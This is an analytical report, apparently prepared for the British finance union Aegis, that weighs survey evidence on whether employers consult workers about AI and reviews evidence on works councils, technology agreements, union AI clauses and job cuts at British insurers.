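Finansförbundet, Sweden's finance union, surveyed its members in early summer 2026 (Andersen, *AI skulle göra jobbet enklare*, 2026). Only 5% of respondents had taken part in decisions on introducing AI, according to *AI avlastar inte finansanställdas arbete* (Andersen, September 2026), which does not give the number of replies.

Taking part in a decision means much more than being consulted. If an insurer asked every handler for comments but left the choice to its purchasing team, the handlers would answer yes to Aegis's question and no to Finansförbundet's. The 5% figure is therefore not evidence that Swedish banks consult workers less than British ones do.

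The union's chair, Camilla Linder, said that elected union representatives are also very rarely involved in these matters, according to both the survey and her conversations with them. If she is right, Swedish employers are not simply consulting representatives without other staff knowing. Linder also thought that some employers had an AI strategy but had failed to explain it to their employees, after presenting grand visions to the outside world.

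Australia's Finance Sector Union asked a question closer to Aegis's in a survey that about 2,200 finance workers answered in November and December 2024. The union's *AI in the finance sector* (2025) reports that more than three quarters said their employer had not discussed the impacts of AI with them, and 13% said it had. Discussing the impacts is less demanding than consultation, since an employer could do it in a single team meeting, but far fewer Australians than Aegis members said their employer had done it.

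The date of the Australian survey may explain part of the difference. In late 2024 only 53% of the Australian respondents said their workplace had introduced AI, so some of the others may have had little to discuss yet. The Australian question was also about conversations with the workers themselves, whereas an Aegis member could say yes on behalf of colleagues. Finally, British employers with a recognised union may really consult more, but the surveys cannot separate these explanations.

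The union repeated its Australian survey a year later and reported that every measure had worsened. On its campaign page, *AI in finance*, it says the newer results show a "lack of meaningful consultation".

Another 29% of the Australians did not know in 2024 whether their workplace used AI. The union describes an adviser at a pension fund who told a customer that "unfortunately" the fund could not make a change she wanted. Software that rated the mood of calls detected the word and marked the conversation as negative, although nobody had complained. The adviser received a preliminary disciplinary letter, which the fund dropped after a review, and only then learned that the software existed. A worker who does not know about such software cannot tell a survey whether the employer consulted anyone about it.

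The Financial Services Union, which covers Ireland, surveyed 604 finance workers over 113 days in the summer and autumn of 2024. The Irish Times' *Most financial sector workers believe AI will lead to job losses* mainly reports their fears and wishes. Respondents wanted to be consulted on the wider use of AI, but the article gives no figure for how many had been. Almost 80% of those who regularly used AI tools said the tools improved their performance, so workers who ask for consultation are not necessarily hostile to the technology.

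### From no say to a lot of say

Organise, an online platform where workers campaign together, asked people across the British economy how much say they felt they had in decisions about AI. In *Worker power in the AI era* (2025), 51.5% chose "none" and said they found out after decisions were made. Another 22.2% said they didn't have much say, 9.1% said they had some because their employer asked for their views, and 8.1% said they had a lot because they were involved in decisions. The remaining 9.1% were unsure.

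On this scale, about 17% of respondents had at least been asked for their views, but only 8% were involved in decisions, which is close to Finansförbundet's 5%. Much of the gap between the Swedish and British union figures could therefore come from what each survey asked. Organise also found that senior and specialist staff, such as a software engineer at a bank, were more likely to have a say. A retail worker complained that new systems simply "appear".

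Organise says that 2,000 users of its platform answered each of its two surveys in November 2025, but the percentages suggest that far fewer answered this question. They exactly match 99 replies, with 51, 22, 9, 9 and 8 people choosing the five answers. The results of another question, on whether AI could increase workers' power, fit 89 replies equally well. These totals are inferred from the percentages, and Organise does not explain the discrepancy. If only 99 people answered, the sampling error on the 51.5% would be almost 10 points even for a random sample, and people who join a campaigning platform are not a random sample of workers.

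### How biased the surveys would have to be

All four surveys with a figure on involvement relied on people who chose to reply, which could bias the results. A fair test is how strong that bias would have to be to change the conclusion. In the Aegis survey, 38.5% of respondents reported consultation and 61.5% did not. For the true share to be half, members who had seen no consultation, or did not know of any, would have to be 1.6 times as likely to reply as members who had. The last column of the table gives this ratio for each survey.

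| Who replied | When | What they reported | Share | Bias needed for a true share of half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British finance union members | July–August 2026 | Workers consulted or engaged before AI or new technology came in | 38.5% | 1.6 times |
| British workers on a campaigning platform | November 2025 | Employer asks for their views or involves them in decisions | 17% | 4.8 times |
| Australian finance workers | November–December 2024 | Employer has discussed AI's impacts with them | 13% | 6.7 times |
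| Swedish finance union members | Early summer 2026 | Took part in decisions on introducing AI | 5% | 19 times |

A bias of 1.6 times would be quite ordinary in a voluntary survey by a campaigning union, but one of nearly seven times would be much harder to explain, particularly with 2,200 replies. It is therefore fairly safe to say that most Australian finance workers had not discussed AI's impacts with their employer by the end of 2024, and that few Swedish finance workers help to decide on it. The same test does not show that most Aegis members went without consultation.

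The order of the rows doesn't show which country treats its workers best, because the surveys used different standards and were done at different times. Even so, direct involvement in decisions about AI is uncommon, and no survey put it above 10%. Being asked for an opinion is probably more common, but the estimates vary too much to give a useful figure for Britain.

### What surveys of the wider workforce add

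A representative survey could settle much of this, but the main British ones have tended to cover other topics. For *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), the Policy Institute at King's College London commissioned an April 2026 survey of 2,000 UK adults, including 1,215 workers. The sample was weighted to match the population by age, education, region and other characteristics. A separate survey covered 506 senior decision-makers at businesses with more than ten employees. Neither survey included a question on whether employers had consulted staff about AI.

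The closest question was about guidance, and some 42% of workers said their employer had given them no clear guidance on whether to use AI tools. In Henley Business School's *New survey finds AI acceptance on the rise*, which covered 2,900 full-time UK workers in 2026, 60% said their employer had no guidelines on AI or that they were unsure whether it had any, down from 68% a year earlier. An employer that has not told staff whether they may use a chatbot has probably not consulted them about it either, but this evidence is indirect because some firms hold long discussions with a union before they publish any rules.

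Henley also found more trust than the union surveys might suggest. About 55% of workers trusted their employer to be transparent about whether AI could lead to job losses or significant changes to roles. This is compatible with little consultation, because workers can trust a manager to tell them about a decision without expecting to influence it.

The wider surveys are more useful for checking another Aegis finding, that more than eight in ten respondents were concerned about their jobs. In the King's College London survey, 38% of workers were worried that AI would replace their own job, and 55% were not. In Henley's survey, 36% had the same worry. Acas found in a YouGov poll of employees in Britain that 26% were worried about AI leading to job losses, but the poll asked people to name their biggest concerns, which tends to produce lower figures.

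Most of the gap could come from the wording. A claims handler who feels sure of keeping the job may still be concerned that AI will affect it by raising the daily target or taking away the pleasant calls. The sample matters too, because workers with a higher education were more worried about being replaced than those without (45% compared with 34%), and finance probably employs more graduates than most industries. Even so, union surveys generally find more worry than representative ones. GMB's *Half workers worried AI will take their job* (2026) surveyed more than 5,000 workers across several sectors and found that 48% feared losing their job to AI. Among the Australian finance workers, 61% felt that AI threatened theirs.

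GMB's is the largest of these British surveys, but its published results contain no figure on consultation. In it, 29% of workers said their employer had already introduced AI, far below the 85% in Aegis's survey. Finance has taken up AI faster than most industries, and Aegis's broader question would also have counted ordinary software. A survey of the whole economy might therefore find that few workers had been consulted on AI partly because many employers had not yet introduced it.

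### Employers and workers describe AI differently

Employers describe AI's effects at work more positively than workers do. When King's College London asked employers about AI's main effect on jobs in their own organisation so far, 56% said it was assisting workers and 12% said it was replacing them. Among workers, 29% chose each answer. Of employers using AI, 86% reported improved productivity, while 33% of workers who used it said it made them better at their job.

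These gaps are large, but the two groups were not always asked the same question. Employers were asked about their own firm, while workers were asked about jobs in general, so news of job cuts at other firms may have influenced their answers. A tool can also raise a company's productivity without making individual employees feel more skilled. The two samples came from different workplaces, and the employers' survey excluded the smallest businesses.

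The difference in communication bears most directly on consultation. Some 88% of employers were confident that they understood well how their staff used AI. This seems at odds with the 42% of workers who had no clear guidance, although a manager could understand what staff do without having told them what to do. The employers' confidence may still be misplaced, as the consultant Kayur Rughani's story of the call-summary software suggests.

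A dispute in Australia allows a closer comparison of employer and union accounts of the same practice. In late 2024, the Finance Sector Union and Commonwealth Bank discussed consultation. According to the union, the bank said it was consulting staff broadly and that workers were asking for specific AI tools. The union replied that it had not found any member who could confirm this.

Both accounts could be true. The bank might have spoken mainly to volunteers in pilot projects and to specialists and managers, who are less likely to belong to the union. A large bank could hold hundreds of such conversations without reaching most branch or call-centre staff. The union's failure to find a witness is weak evidence that no consultation took place, but better evidence that any consultation reached few union members.

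A survey of employers would therefore probably find much more consultation than a survey of their workers, even if everyone answered honestly. The home insurer that spoke to 12 representatives would count as an employer that consults. But if only those representatives knew about the talks, just 2% of its 600 employees would report being consulted. Anyone reporting how many consult has to specify whether the figure covers firms or people, and whether talks with a union are enough.

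### Whether people want workers to have a say

In July 2025, the polling company Survation surveyed 2,600 British adults for the TUC (Jackson, 2025, *Over Half of UK Adults Worried About AI’s Impact on Their Job*). Half agreed that workers and trade unions should have an equal say with business over AI (HRreview, *Majority fear AI will threaten jobs, TUC poll finds*). An equal say would go well beyond consultation, so support for Aegis's milder request may be higher.

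But people tend to agree with a statement that sounds fair, especially when it mentions no drawback. When King's College London made respondents choose, 52% of workers said they would protect jobs and working conditions even if this meant slower adoption of AI and weaker growth, 25% would encourage adoption even if some jobs were lost or changed, and the rest did not know. Employers were almost equally divided, with 48% for protecting jobs and 47% for adoption. Managers may therefore be less united against the unions' concerns than their trade bodies' statements suggest.

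When Organise asked its users what would help them feel more confident about AI at work, only 16.7% chose being involved in decisions. About twice as many, 33.9%, wanted to know that AI would not monitor or replace workers, while 25.3% wanted clear rules or agreements on how it affects jobs and 19.9% wanted better information. The percentages are consistent with a sample of only 186 replies, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but their order is plausible. Many workers probably value consultation mainly for the job security and limits on monitoring they hope it will bring.

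## Whether consultation and union agreements change the outcome

Workers who ask for a say over AI usually want something specific, such as a secure job or a fair daily target. There is fairly strong evidence that works councils, the elected staff bodies common in Germany, have helped workers get some of this when factories automated. The evidence for consultation on its own, which is most of what Aegis asks for, is weaker because it comes mainly from surveys that cannot show whether consultation caused the better outcomes. Union agreements on technology have had mixed results in Britain and abroad.

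### What consulted workers report

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, surveyed 5,334 workers and 2,053 firms in finance and manufacturing across seven countries, including the UK. *Social dialogue and collective bargaining in the age of artificial intelligence* (Cazes, 2023) found that workers who used AI were 9 percentage points more likely to say it had improved their health and safety if their company consulted staff or their representatives on new technology than if it did not. In finance, some gaps between these two groups were as large as 18 points, according to Statista's *Share of employers that have consulted workers on AI*.

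It is not entirely clear whether the 9 points reflect the opinions of workers or employers. Cazes attributes the answers to workers, but the note under the accompanying chart describes a question put to employers. If employers answered, those that took the trouble to consult their staff may well believe that it helped. The survey also predates the spread of chatbots through offices, so it provides little evidence about the tools Aegis members now encounter.

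The bigger problem is that well-run firms may both consult more and introduce technology better. Suppose consultation has no effect at all, and 70% of workers at well-run insurers say AI made their work safer, compared with 50% at badly run ones. If three quarters of the insurers that consult are well run, but only 30% of those that don't, then 65% of consulted workers will report an improvement, compared with 56% of the others, a 9-point gap that consultation did not cause.

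Cazes accepts that the survey cannot establish cause, and adds that being consulted might make people feel better about AI "even if little has changed". Training may also explain the result. Lane, Williams and Broecke (2023), who first reported the survey in *The impact of AI on the workplace*, found better outcomes for workers where employers provided training as well as where they consulted, and the same employers may have done both.

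Cazes also analysed a 2019 survey of 45,420 workplaces in 33 European countries. The drop in heavy lifting associated with advanced technology was 3 points larger in workplaces with a works council than in those without one, and 4 points larger where staff had a health and safety representative or committee. Works councils also seemed to reduce the risk of long hours, and safety representatives were associated with more help and support at work. These two results would matter more to a claims handler than the drop in heavy lifting.

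This analysis allowed for each workplace's size, industry and country, but not for how well it was managed. It also defined AI very broadly, including robots, wearable devices and any system that set the pace of work or monitored performance. Many of those systems would not count as AI today.

### Whether worker representation holds technology back

Economists have a more precise version of the employers' worry about delay. An insurer that has spent £5 million on claims software cannot easily resell it, so a strong union could then demand a large share of the savings. An insurer that expects this may not buy the software.

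In *Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice*, Belloc, Burdin and Landini (2023) analysed a 2019 survey of more than 20,000 European workplaces, about a quarter of which had a union, works council or similar body. Those with such a body were 1.4 percentage points more likely to use robots and 3.8 points more likely to use digital tools for analysing data, after allowing for differences in size, age, industry, country and workforce. The difference is sizeable for robots, which only 7% of all workplaces used, but modest for digital tools, which 45% used.

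Good, modern management might explain why a firm has both a staff body and up-to-date software. To account for this, Belloc and his colleagues used an Italian rule that lets employees set up a representative body once a firm has more than 15 employees. A firm with 16 employees is probably managed much like a firm with 15, so if the slightly larger firms invest differently, the right to representation is a more likely reason than the quality of their managers.

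Around this threshold, representation raised purchases of advanced digital tools by about 6 points. It had no clear effect on robots and no effect on hiring, departures or workforce growth. Training and improvements to working processes became more common. Belloc and colleagues warn that the results depend on the type of technology and on technical choices in the analysis. Other Italian employment rules also start to apply at about this size, although the researchers tried to allow for them. A firm of 16 people, where everyone knows the owner, is also very different from an insurer with 600 staff.

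German studies are less favourable to works councils. Cazes cites research by Genz, Bellmann and Matthes that found workplaces with a works council used less automation and digital technology, except where many employees did physically demanding work. Schneider, Stettes and Vogel found no significant link in either direction. They also reported that in 2018 more than 90% of managements either agreed with their works council from the start or eventually negotiated a joint solution.

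Together, these studies make it unlikely that worker representation does much to stop firms buying technology. They do not settle the complaint about speed, because they recorded only whether a workplace used a technology, not how long it took to decide. An insurer that bought claims software three months late because of consultation would look the same in these figures as one that bought it on time.

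### German factories that bought robots

The best evidence on what happens to workers comes from German factories. Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker (2025), in *Organized Labor Versus Robots*, used administrative records to follow 17,721 production workers at 718 plants, some of which installed their first robots between 2015 and 2018. They paired each worker at a plant that did with a similar worker in the same industry at a plant that never used robots. Either both plants had a works council or neither did.

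They then measured how the arrival of robots changed careers at plants with a works council and at plants without one, and subtracted the second result from the first. This cancels out any permanent advantage of works council plants, such as keeping staff longer whether or not robots arrive.

| Outcome when robots arrived | Plants with a works council compared with plants without | How they measured it |
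|---|---|---|
| Production workers still at the plant | About 4 points more likely | Matched workers, followed over time |
| Workers aged 55 and over in any job | About 2 points more likely | Matched workers, followed over time |
| Pay of workers in routine manual jobs | About 3.5% higher | Matched workers, followed over time |
| Share of staff trained during the change | 14.5 points higher | Comparison of plants that bought robots |
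| Value added per worker afterwards | About 30% higher | Comparison of plants that bought robots |

The difference in pay arose because routine workers' wages fell at plants without a works council but stayed roughly level at plants with one. The four-point difference in departures is a large part of normal turnover, since only about 12% of production workers had left their plant after three years.

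The protection disadvantaged people outside the plant. Total employment changed by about the same amount with or without a works council, but plants with one hired significantly fewer new people while they were automating. If the home insurer's handlers won similar protection, the insurer might take on fewer trainees, and the Aegis charter does little to help trainees.

The last two rows of the table are weaker evidence because each rests on fewer than 300 observations, and Findeisen and colleagues describe them as patterns, not causal effects. Plants with works councils may already have been more productive before they installed robots. Schlenker goes further in *Technologisation*, a summary from ZEW, the institute where he works, and says that works councils ensure that firms install suitable robots and train their staff properly. That is plausible, but the figures don't prove it. IZA World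 of Labor's *Do works councils raise or lower firm productivity?* notes that the average productivity benefit of works councils in Germany has been shrinking for 20 years.

Even the results on jobs and pay could partly reflect good management, since a well-run plant might handle the arrival of robots better for reasons unrelated to its works council. The retention result held when the researchers controlled for plant size and other investments made at the same time, though it became less precise. They had no direct measure of management quality.

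The main difficulty for Aegis is that a German works council has much stronger powers than a right to comment. It can object to a dismissal, which the employer may then have to defend in a labour court, and it shares decisions on working hours and on monitoring at work. The factory results are therefore good evidence for rights of that kind, but only indirect evidence for a promise to consult.

### Works councils and AI

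Research on AI itself is at an earlier stage. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Worker Voice and AI Adoption* describes the subject as "largely unstudied". The institute is combining company records with new surveys of German employers to find out whether works councils change the kind of AI firms adopt, but the project runs until September 2028.

For now, the most useful source is *The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace* (Krzywdzinski and Wotschack, 2026), a survey of German companies that all have works councils. It is based on 2025 interviews with managers at 440 companies and works council members at 233 of them. Only 35% of the works councils said management consulted them when planning new technology, although 53% were involved in introducing it. German law gives every works council rights over new technology, yet about half said they had little involvement at any stage and had to fight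 for their existing rights.

Other results were more encouraging for the works councils. The number of companies with a specific agreement on AI rose from 4 in 2024 to 31 a year later. Part of that rise could have come from a change in the sample, but the number also rose from 2 to 12 among the 160 companies that took part in both years. The share of works council members who said management had told them enough to understand the AI in use rose from 25% to 37%.

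Employees also seemed to accept AI more readily where the works council had a part in introducing it. This finding has the same weakness as the OECD result, because a company with good labour relations is likely to have both an involved works council and staff who are relaxed about AI. The survey covered only companies with works councils, so it cannot show what difference having one makes.

Some employers' advisers nonetheless treat early involvement as good business. CHRO Association's *A Toolkit for Negotiating AI Works Agreements in Germany*, written for heads of personnel, recommends bringing works councils in early and preparing a technical briefing before talks begin. It also advises writing agreements about categories of AI use rather than named products, because companies replace their tools so often. If the home insurer agreed rules for any software that times its handlers, for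 example, it would not need a new agreement when it changed supplier. The toolkit also warns that a bad agreement can tie employers to terms that are hard to keep.

Doellgast, Wagner and O'Brady compared call centres at two similar telecoms companies, one in Germany and one in Norway. Worker representatives at both companies protected workers' privacy and their freedom to use their own judgement when management brought in remote monitoring and software for managing staff. The representatives drew on different sources of power, including rights to share in decisions, data protection law and established habits of cooperation with management. Two cases cannot show how often this works, but they suggest that a British union would need some means of making the employer take it seriously, though not necessarily an exact copy of the German system.

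### Britain's new technology agreements

Aegis's charter has a British precedent in the "new technology agreements" that unions asked employers to sign in the late 1970s, when computers and word processors began to reach offices. In 1979 the TUC gave negotiators a checklist that included early information, agreement before any change, job security, retraining and a share of the gains. The TUC also wanted employers not to use data from the new machines to measure how well individuals worked. Most of these demands are similar to Aegis's.

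Robin Williams and Fred Steward assessed about 240 agreements signed between 1977 and 1983, most of them covering white-collar staff, in *Technology agreements in Great Britain* (1985). The unions had generally won much less than the TUC's checklist proposed. Employers were fairly willing to promise information and consultation, and to agree health and safety terms such as rest breaks for people who worked at screens. Few agreements gave a union real influence over the choice or design of a system before management had settled on it.

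An employer could therefore honour an agreement and still leave the union discussing screen breaks for a system it had no part in choosing. The agreements may have done more than this in some places, since their texts do not show what good representatives achieved with them. But some employers may also have ignored what they had signed.

Unemployment rose steeply in the early 1980s and union membership began a long decline, so unions had little leverage to seek stronger terms and employers had less reason to sign. The idea faded during the decade. Aegis is trying again with a similar list, but its charter mostly asks for consultation, a more modest demand than the TUC's call for agreement before any change.

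### The 45 jobs at Commonwealth Bank

A more recent case went better for the union. In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot that answers phone calls. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week.

The Finance Sector Union challenged this at the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. The union said that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering staff overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August, before the tribunal had ruled, the bank reversed the decision and apologised. It accepted that its assessment had not properly considered all the relevant business factors and that the jobs were not redundant. The 45 employees could keep their jobs, move to other roles in the bank or leave.

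The people answering the phones knew that the lines were still busy, just as the home insurer's handlers know about burst pipes. If the bank had asked its phone staff before it announced the cuts, it would probably have avoided an embarrassing reversal, which supports the practical argument for consultation.

But consultation did not save these jobs. The union had a specific claim it could check, members who could contradict the bank, and a tribunal to take the dispute to. It also had a lot of press attention, which a dispute with a smaller employer might not have attracted. The bank kept the bot, and if the software had worked as well as the bank first thought, the same challenge might have won the staff better terms but not their jobs.

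One well-known success is also weak evidence of how often such challenges work, since nobody reports the cases that unions quietly lose. The Finance Sector Union itself does not think Australian finance workers have enough protection. It wants a three-year halt to job losses caused by AI, and says its interviews with members found rushed launches and minimal training.

### AI clauses in North American contracts

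Unions in the United States have won more specific promises than Aegis is asking for, mostly in media and entertainment. The NewsGuild, which represents journalists, has 85 to 90 contracts with explicit AI provisions, its president told Axios in *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning*. At ZeniMax, a video game company owned by Microsoft, the union contract requires management to notify the union and negotiate before introducing new AI tools. The company also agreed in the contract that AI should support workers and not replace them.

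At least one of these clauses has worked when an employer ignored it. According to Axios, journalists at Politico forced management into arbitration after it introduced inaccurate AI reporting tools without the union's permission, and management then withdrew the tools.

The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, published in November 2026 with the technology institute of the main American union federation, also points to protection against displacement and limits on surveillance that unions have already won. These clauses show what employers have been willing to sign, but no study appears to have tested whether workers covered by them have kept more jobs than similar workers without them. The gains have also hardly reached finance, where unions represent only 1.1% of American workers.

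Canadian unions have met more resistance. Hospital staff in Ontario cannot legally strike, so if talks fail, an arbitration board sets the terms of their contract. In August 2026, a board setting terms for 14,000 staff at 57 hospitals rejected a union's request for notice whenever a hospital expected to use AI, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026). The board said the contract's existing clause on technological change was broad enough to cover AI.

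The defeat was limited, because the hospitals still have to follow the existing clause when AI brings about a change it covers. But the union had wanted to be told about any expected use of AI, and a hospital may now decide that the clause doesn't cover a particular tool. The ruling gives unions a reason to check their existing agreements before asking for new ones. Aegis could do the same, because a recognition agreement that mentions new technology or working methods may already cover AI.

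A threatened strike at the University of Toronto led to a settlement that added some job protections and a "letter of intent" on AI, according to Wexler (2026) in *The new fight for labour rights in the age of AI*. The university had planned to save $20 million by not replacing staff who left, and its contract talks with a union group of more than 6,100 employees had stalled over job security. In the letter, the university recognised the need to protect employees' data, use human judgement in employment decisions, offer AI training and monitor AI's effects on administrative work.

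These commitments are close to clauses 3 to 5 of the Aegis charter. A member of the union's bargaining team called the wording "a huge win", although it does not stop the university from using AI to do its staff's work. The union needed a credible threat to strike at the start of term to win these commitments.

### A dispute at an insurer, and agreements in Europe

The closest parallel to the home insurer's case is a dispute at AIG's Israeli business. In August 2026 the workers' committee and the Histadrut, Israel's main union federation, declared a formal labour dispute after nearly a year of talks on a new collective agreement. The dispute was over pay and an AI voice agent that the insurer was already testing. The workers said the agent would "simulate, one to one" the work of the insurer's representatives.

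The workers wanted rules on AI in the agreement itself, so that the voice agent could not harm staff. AIG told The Jerusalem Post (*Labor dispute at AIG*) that it would introduce AI responsibly and talk to employee representatives "in accordance with the law". The declaration of a labor dispute began a compulsory 15-day period for further talks, after which the workers could take industrial action.

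The company and its staff disagreed about whether the company was acting alone, but the pilot started before they had agreed on any rules. The same could happen under the Aegis charter, which doesn't mention trials.

European unions have more experience of bargaining over AI, but agreements are still uncommon. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) cites a study by Eurofound, an EU research agency, in which 20% of unions in service industries reported a collective agreement that dealt with AI. The study also found that 42% were in talks or negotiations on the subject, so more agreements may follow.

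In Belgium, talks in banking and insurance linked AI training to the industry's training funds and built on an older collective agreement. That agreement requires employers to give written information and consult staff when new technology has significant effects on jobs or working conditions. A Belgian insurer buying claims software with such effects therefore already has to inform and consult its staff, and a fund can help pay for training.

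Since 2021, Spanish law has required employers to tell employee representatives about the parameters, rules and instructions behind any algorithm that affects working conditions, hiring or whether people keep their jobs. If the home insurer were in Madrid, the workers' representatives could ask how the software turned a handler's timings into a score. They could not use this right to make the insurer change the score, but they would know what to argue about in the next round of bargaining. Spain's banking agreement also guarantees a human decision, which representatives can enforce.

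### How the Aegis charter measures up

The charter's strongest demand is that employers consult workers before deciding to introduce AI. Only about a third of the German works councils were consulted at that stage, and most of the British agreements of the 1980s also left unions out of it. No study has isolated the effect of timing, so the argument for early consultation rests mainly on cases like Commonwealth Bank, where an earlier conversation would have required almost nothing of the bank. The charter does not mention trials, and this omission could undo much of the benefit of consulting early.

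The charter is vaguer about information, and does not say what an employer must tell the union before buying software. Spanish representatives can ask for the rules the software follows, and Belgian employers have to provide their information in writing. In the next version of its charter, Aegis could require employers to state which tasks the software will do, what it records about each person and how it produces any score.

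Information about AI is of limited use to workers who cannot interpret it. In Germany, a works council can bring in an outside expert on AI at the company's expense. Only 17% of the works councils in the survey by Krzywdzinski and Wotschack had done so, and members reported that outside advice was becoming harder to get. More than a quarter said they disagreed with management over what counted as AI, possibly because the answer can decide whether the company has to pay for the expert. Aegis's charter does not provide for expert help, and a union of about 4,000 members is unlikely to have many specialists. It would have to rely on the TUC, other unions or whatever the supplier chose to explain.

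Enforcement is the charter's largest weakness. Politico's management withdrew the tools after the journalists took it to arbitration, and Commonwealth Bank backed down while a tribunal was considering the dispute. A German works agreement is a binding contract with direct legal effect on employees' terms, as the CHRO Association tells its members. Aegis could seek something similar without waiting for Parliament by asking an employer to write clause 1 into a legally binding recognition agreement that names an arbitrator for disputes. Few British employers choose to sign such agreements, however.

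Bargaining strength may matter as much as an agreement's wording. Doellgast, an employment relations researcher at Cornell University, compared union efforts on AI in several countries and concluded that they work better where employers cannot easily escape them (for example, by outsourcing the work), where workers have support for a collective voice, and where unions include people in less secure jobs. Aegis has some experience with outsourcing from 2012, when Aegon outsourced work.

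In the German factory study, works councils improved retention only where employers could replace workers easily. Where recruits were scarce, plants kept their production workers at similar rates with or without a works council, because losing them was expensive. If AI makes claims handlers easier to replace, they will need strong representation more than they do now, and a voluntary charter will be a weaker substitute for it.

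## AI, job losses and the sharing of gains in British insurance

British insurers have announced about 6,500 job cuts since the end of 2024. Most linked them to mergers, cheaper locations or simpler structures, and only a few mentioned automation. The effect of AI could be larger or smaller than this suggests, because a company can use AI without mentioning it, or mention it when the main cause was something else.

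### The announced cuts

| Insurer | Announced | Jobs | What the company linked the cuts to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviva | December 2024 | Up to 2,300 | Overlap with Direct Line, which it was buying |
| Allianz UK | June 2025 | 650 | Customers' move to digital self-service, and market changes |
| First Central | Late 2025 | 160 | Outsourcing to South Africa |
| Ageas UK | May 2026 | About 1,800 | Mergers, fewer offices, automation and staff turnover |
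| Legal & General | September 2026 | About 1,000 | A complex structure |
| Admiral | September 2026 | About 500 | A plan to save £100 million |
| Axa UK | September 2026 | Up to 60 | A merger |

Aviva's planned job cuts are the largest and the easiest to explain, because they follow its merger with Direct Line. Insurance Journal's *UK Insurer Aviva to Cut Up to 2,300 Jobs* (2024) reported that the combined company would shed 5–7% of its workforce over three years as it removed overlapping roles. City AM's *Aviva's profits surge following Direct Line acquisition* reported that Aviva had removed more than 400 of these roles by the end of 2025 and expects the merger to save £225 million a year by 2028.

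Aviva has been careful not to link job losses to AI. In May 2026 its director of innovation, Jason Chambers, said the company did not expect to reduce headcount as it expanded its use of AI (Insurance Post's *'Categorically' no plans for AI job cuts at Aviva*). In August Jason Storah, who runs its general insurance business in the UK and Ireland, was less definite. He told Insurance Times that Aviva was comparing how many people it needed to grow with how many it would have needed over the past five years. The two statements can both be true, because if Aviva sells 10% more policies with the same staff, nobody loses a job, but the company doesn't create the jobs that growth would once have required.

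Allianz described its cuts as part of becoming a "simpler, digital-led, leaner business", according to Insurance Times. The company also said that technology in cars had reduced the number of accidents. Cars that brake by themselves leave claims handlers with less work even if their employer installs nothing, so consulting staff on office software would not address that loss. In *Allianz to eliminate 650 insurance jobs in the UK amid market pressures*, Sellers also cited AI's growing influence across the industry, rising claims costs and strong competition.

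Legal & General (L&G) began simplifying its business before its Copilot deal with Microsoft, although the announcement of job cuts three months after the deal invites suspicion of a link. IANS's *Legal & General to cut around 1,000 jobs by mid-2027* (2026) reports that António Simões, chief executive since January 2024, had already merged divisions and sold the housebuilder Cala Homes. L&G will seek volunteers first, and has excluded its fund management arm, which was already going through a separate restructuring. Saker-Clark's *Legal & General to cut around 1,000 jobs* (2026) reports that the company has more than 2,000 staff in Cardiff. Professional Adviser's *Legal & General begins 1,000-job cull* (2026) reported in November that the redundancy exercise had begun in September.

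Admiral plans to cut 500 jobs, around 5% of its workforce, as part of £100 million in savings (Simms, 2026, *Admiral to slash 500 jobs as part of £100m savings*). That is £200,000 for each job cut, far more than an ordinary insurance worker costs, so most of the saving probably comes from elsewhere. Some of the work will go to India, where it will still need people, at least for now. Admiral would not say how many of its nearly 2,000 Swansea staff were at risk (Peters, 2026, *Admiral won't say how many Swansea jobs are among the roles going to India*).

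The two smallest cuts in the table look even less like automation. McGee (2026) reported in *Axa UK puts 60 jobs at risk following merger* that Axa's cuts are in its risk, conduct and governance teams. First Central was consulting staff on sending work to South Africa, according to Insurance Post.

### Nearly half the workforce at Ageas

Ageas, a Belgian-owned insurer, plans the largest job cuts relative to its size. It agreed to pay £1.295 billion for Esure, a motor and home insurer (Ageas, 2025), and also bought Acromas, the underwriting business of Saga, which sells insurance to the over-50s. Ageas expects its workforce across Ageas UK and Esure to fall from about 3,800 to 2,000 by 2029, according to Swift (2026), in *Ageas to almost halve its workforce with 1800 job cuts by 2029*.

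Outsourced roles will rise from 400 to 900. The total for both groups will fall from 4,200 to 2,900, so about 1,300 roles will disappear and 500 may move to another company. In *Ageas slashes UK jobs as personal lines consolidation bites*, Recamara expects outside firms to take on more claims, customer service and back-office work.

Ageas told Insurance Times that the cuts were due to duplicated roles, fewer offices, "digitisation and automation", and people leaving without being replaced. It did not say how many of the 1,800 jobs each accounted for. If the extra outsourced roles replace in-house ones, automation could account for anywhere from almost none of the cuts to about 1,300 of them.

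Attrition can cut jobs, but it does not explain why the company no longer needs them. If 10% of the 3,800 employees left each year and Ageas replaced none of them, about 1,030 jobs would be gone after three years, more than half the planned reduction. Redundancy law would not require consultation over those empty posts.

Comparing Ageas with Aviva doesn't isolate the effect of automation either, because the businesses being combined overlap to different degrees. Ageas plans to remove 31% of its roles, even after allowing for outsourcing, compared with 5–7% at Aviva. Ageas UK and Esure both sell motor and home insurance, and nearly every department at one has a counterpart at the other. Aviva also has pension, health and overseas businesses that hardly overlapped with Direct Line.

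Ageas UK's chief executive, Ant Middle, was open early on that jobs would go. The day after the Esure deal closed in September 2025, he said there was "a reality" when it came to staff, according to Insurance Post's *Ageas CEO 'realistic' on redundancies as Esure and Saga integration begins*. About three months of detailed planning followed, and integration began in January 2026. Middle told Insurance Times that the company spoke to its own staff first and gave them as much information as it could. That is a good standard for informing staff, but it doesn't show whether they could have changed the target of 2,000.

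Ageas has also promised retraining and redeployment "wherever possible". In clause 2 of its charter, Aegis asks employers to explore much the same alternatives when AI could reduce staff numbers, so an insurer could follow most of the clause and still halve its workforce.

### The sale of Aegon UK

None of these insurers appears on Aegis's published lists of employers. The biggest known change for the union's members is at Aegon UK, which grew out of the Edinburgh insurer where Aegis began. Aegon (2026) announced on 15 April that it would sell Aegon UK to Standard Life, a pensions and savings company, for £2 billion. Aegon will receive a 15.3% stake in Standard Life and £750 million in cash, less any money it takes out of the business before the sale completes.

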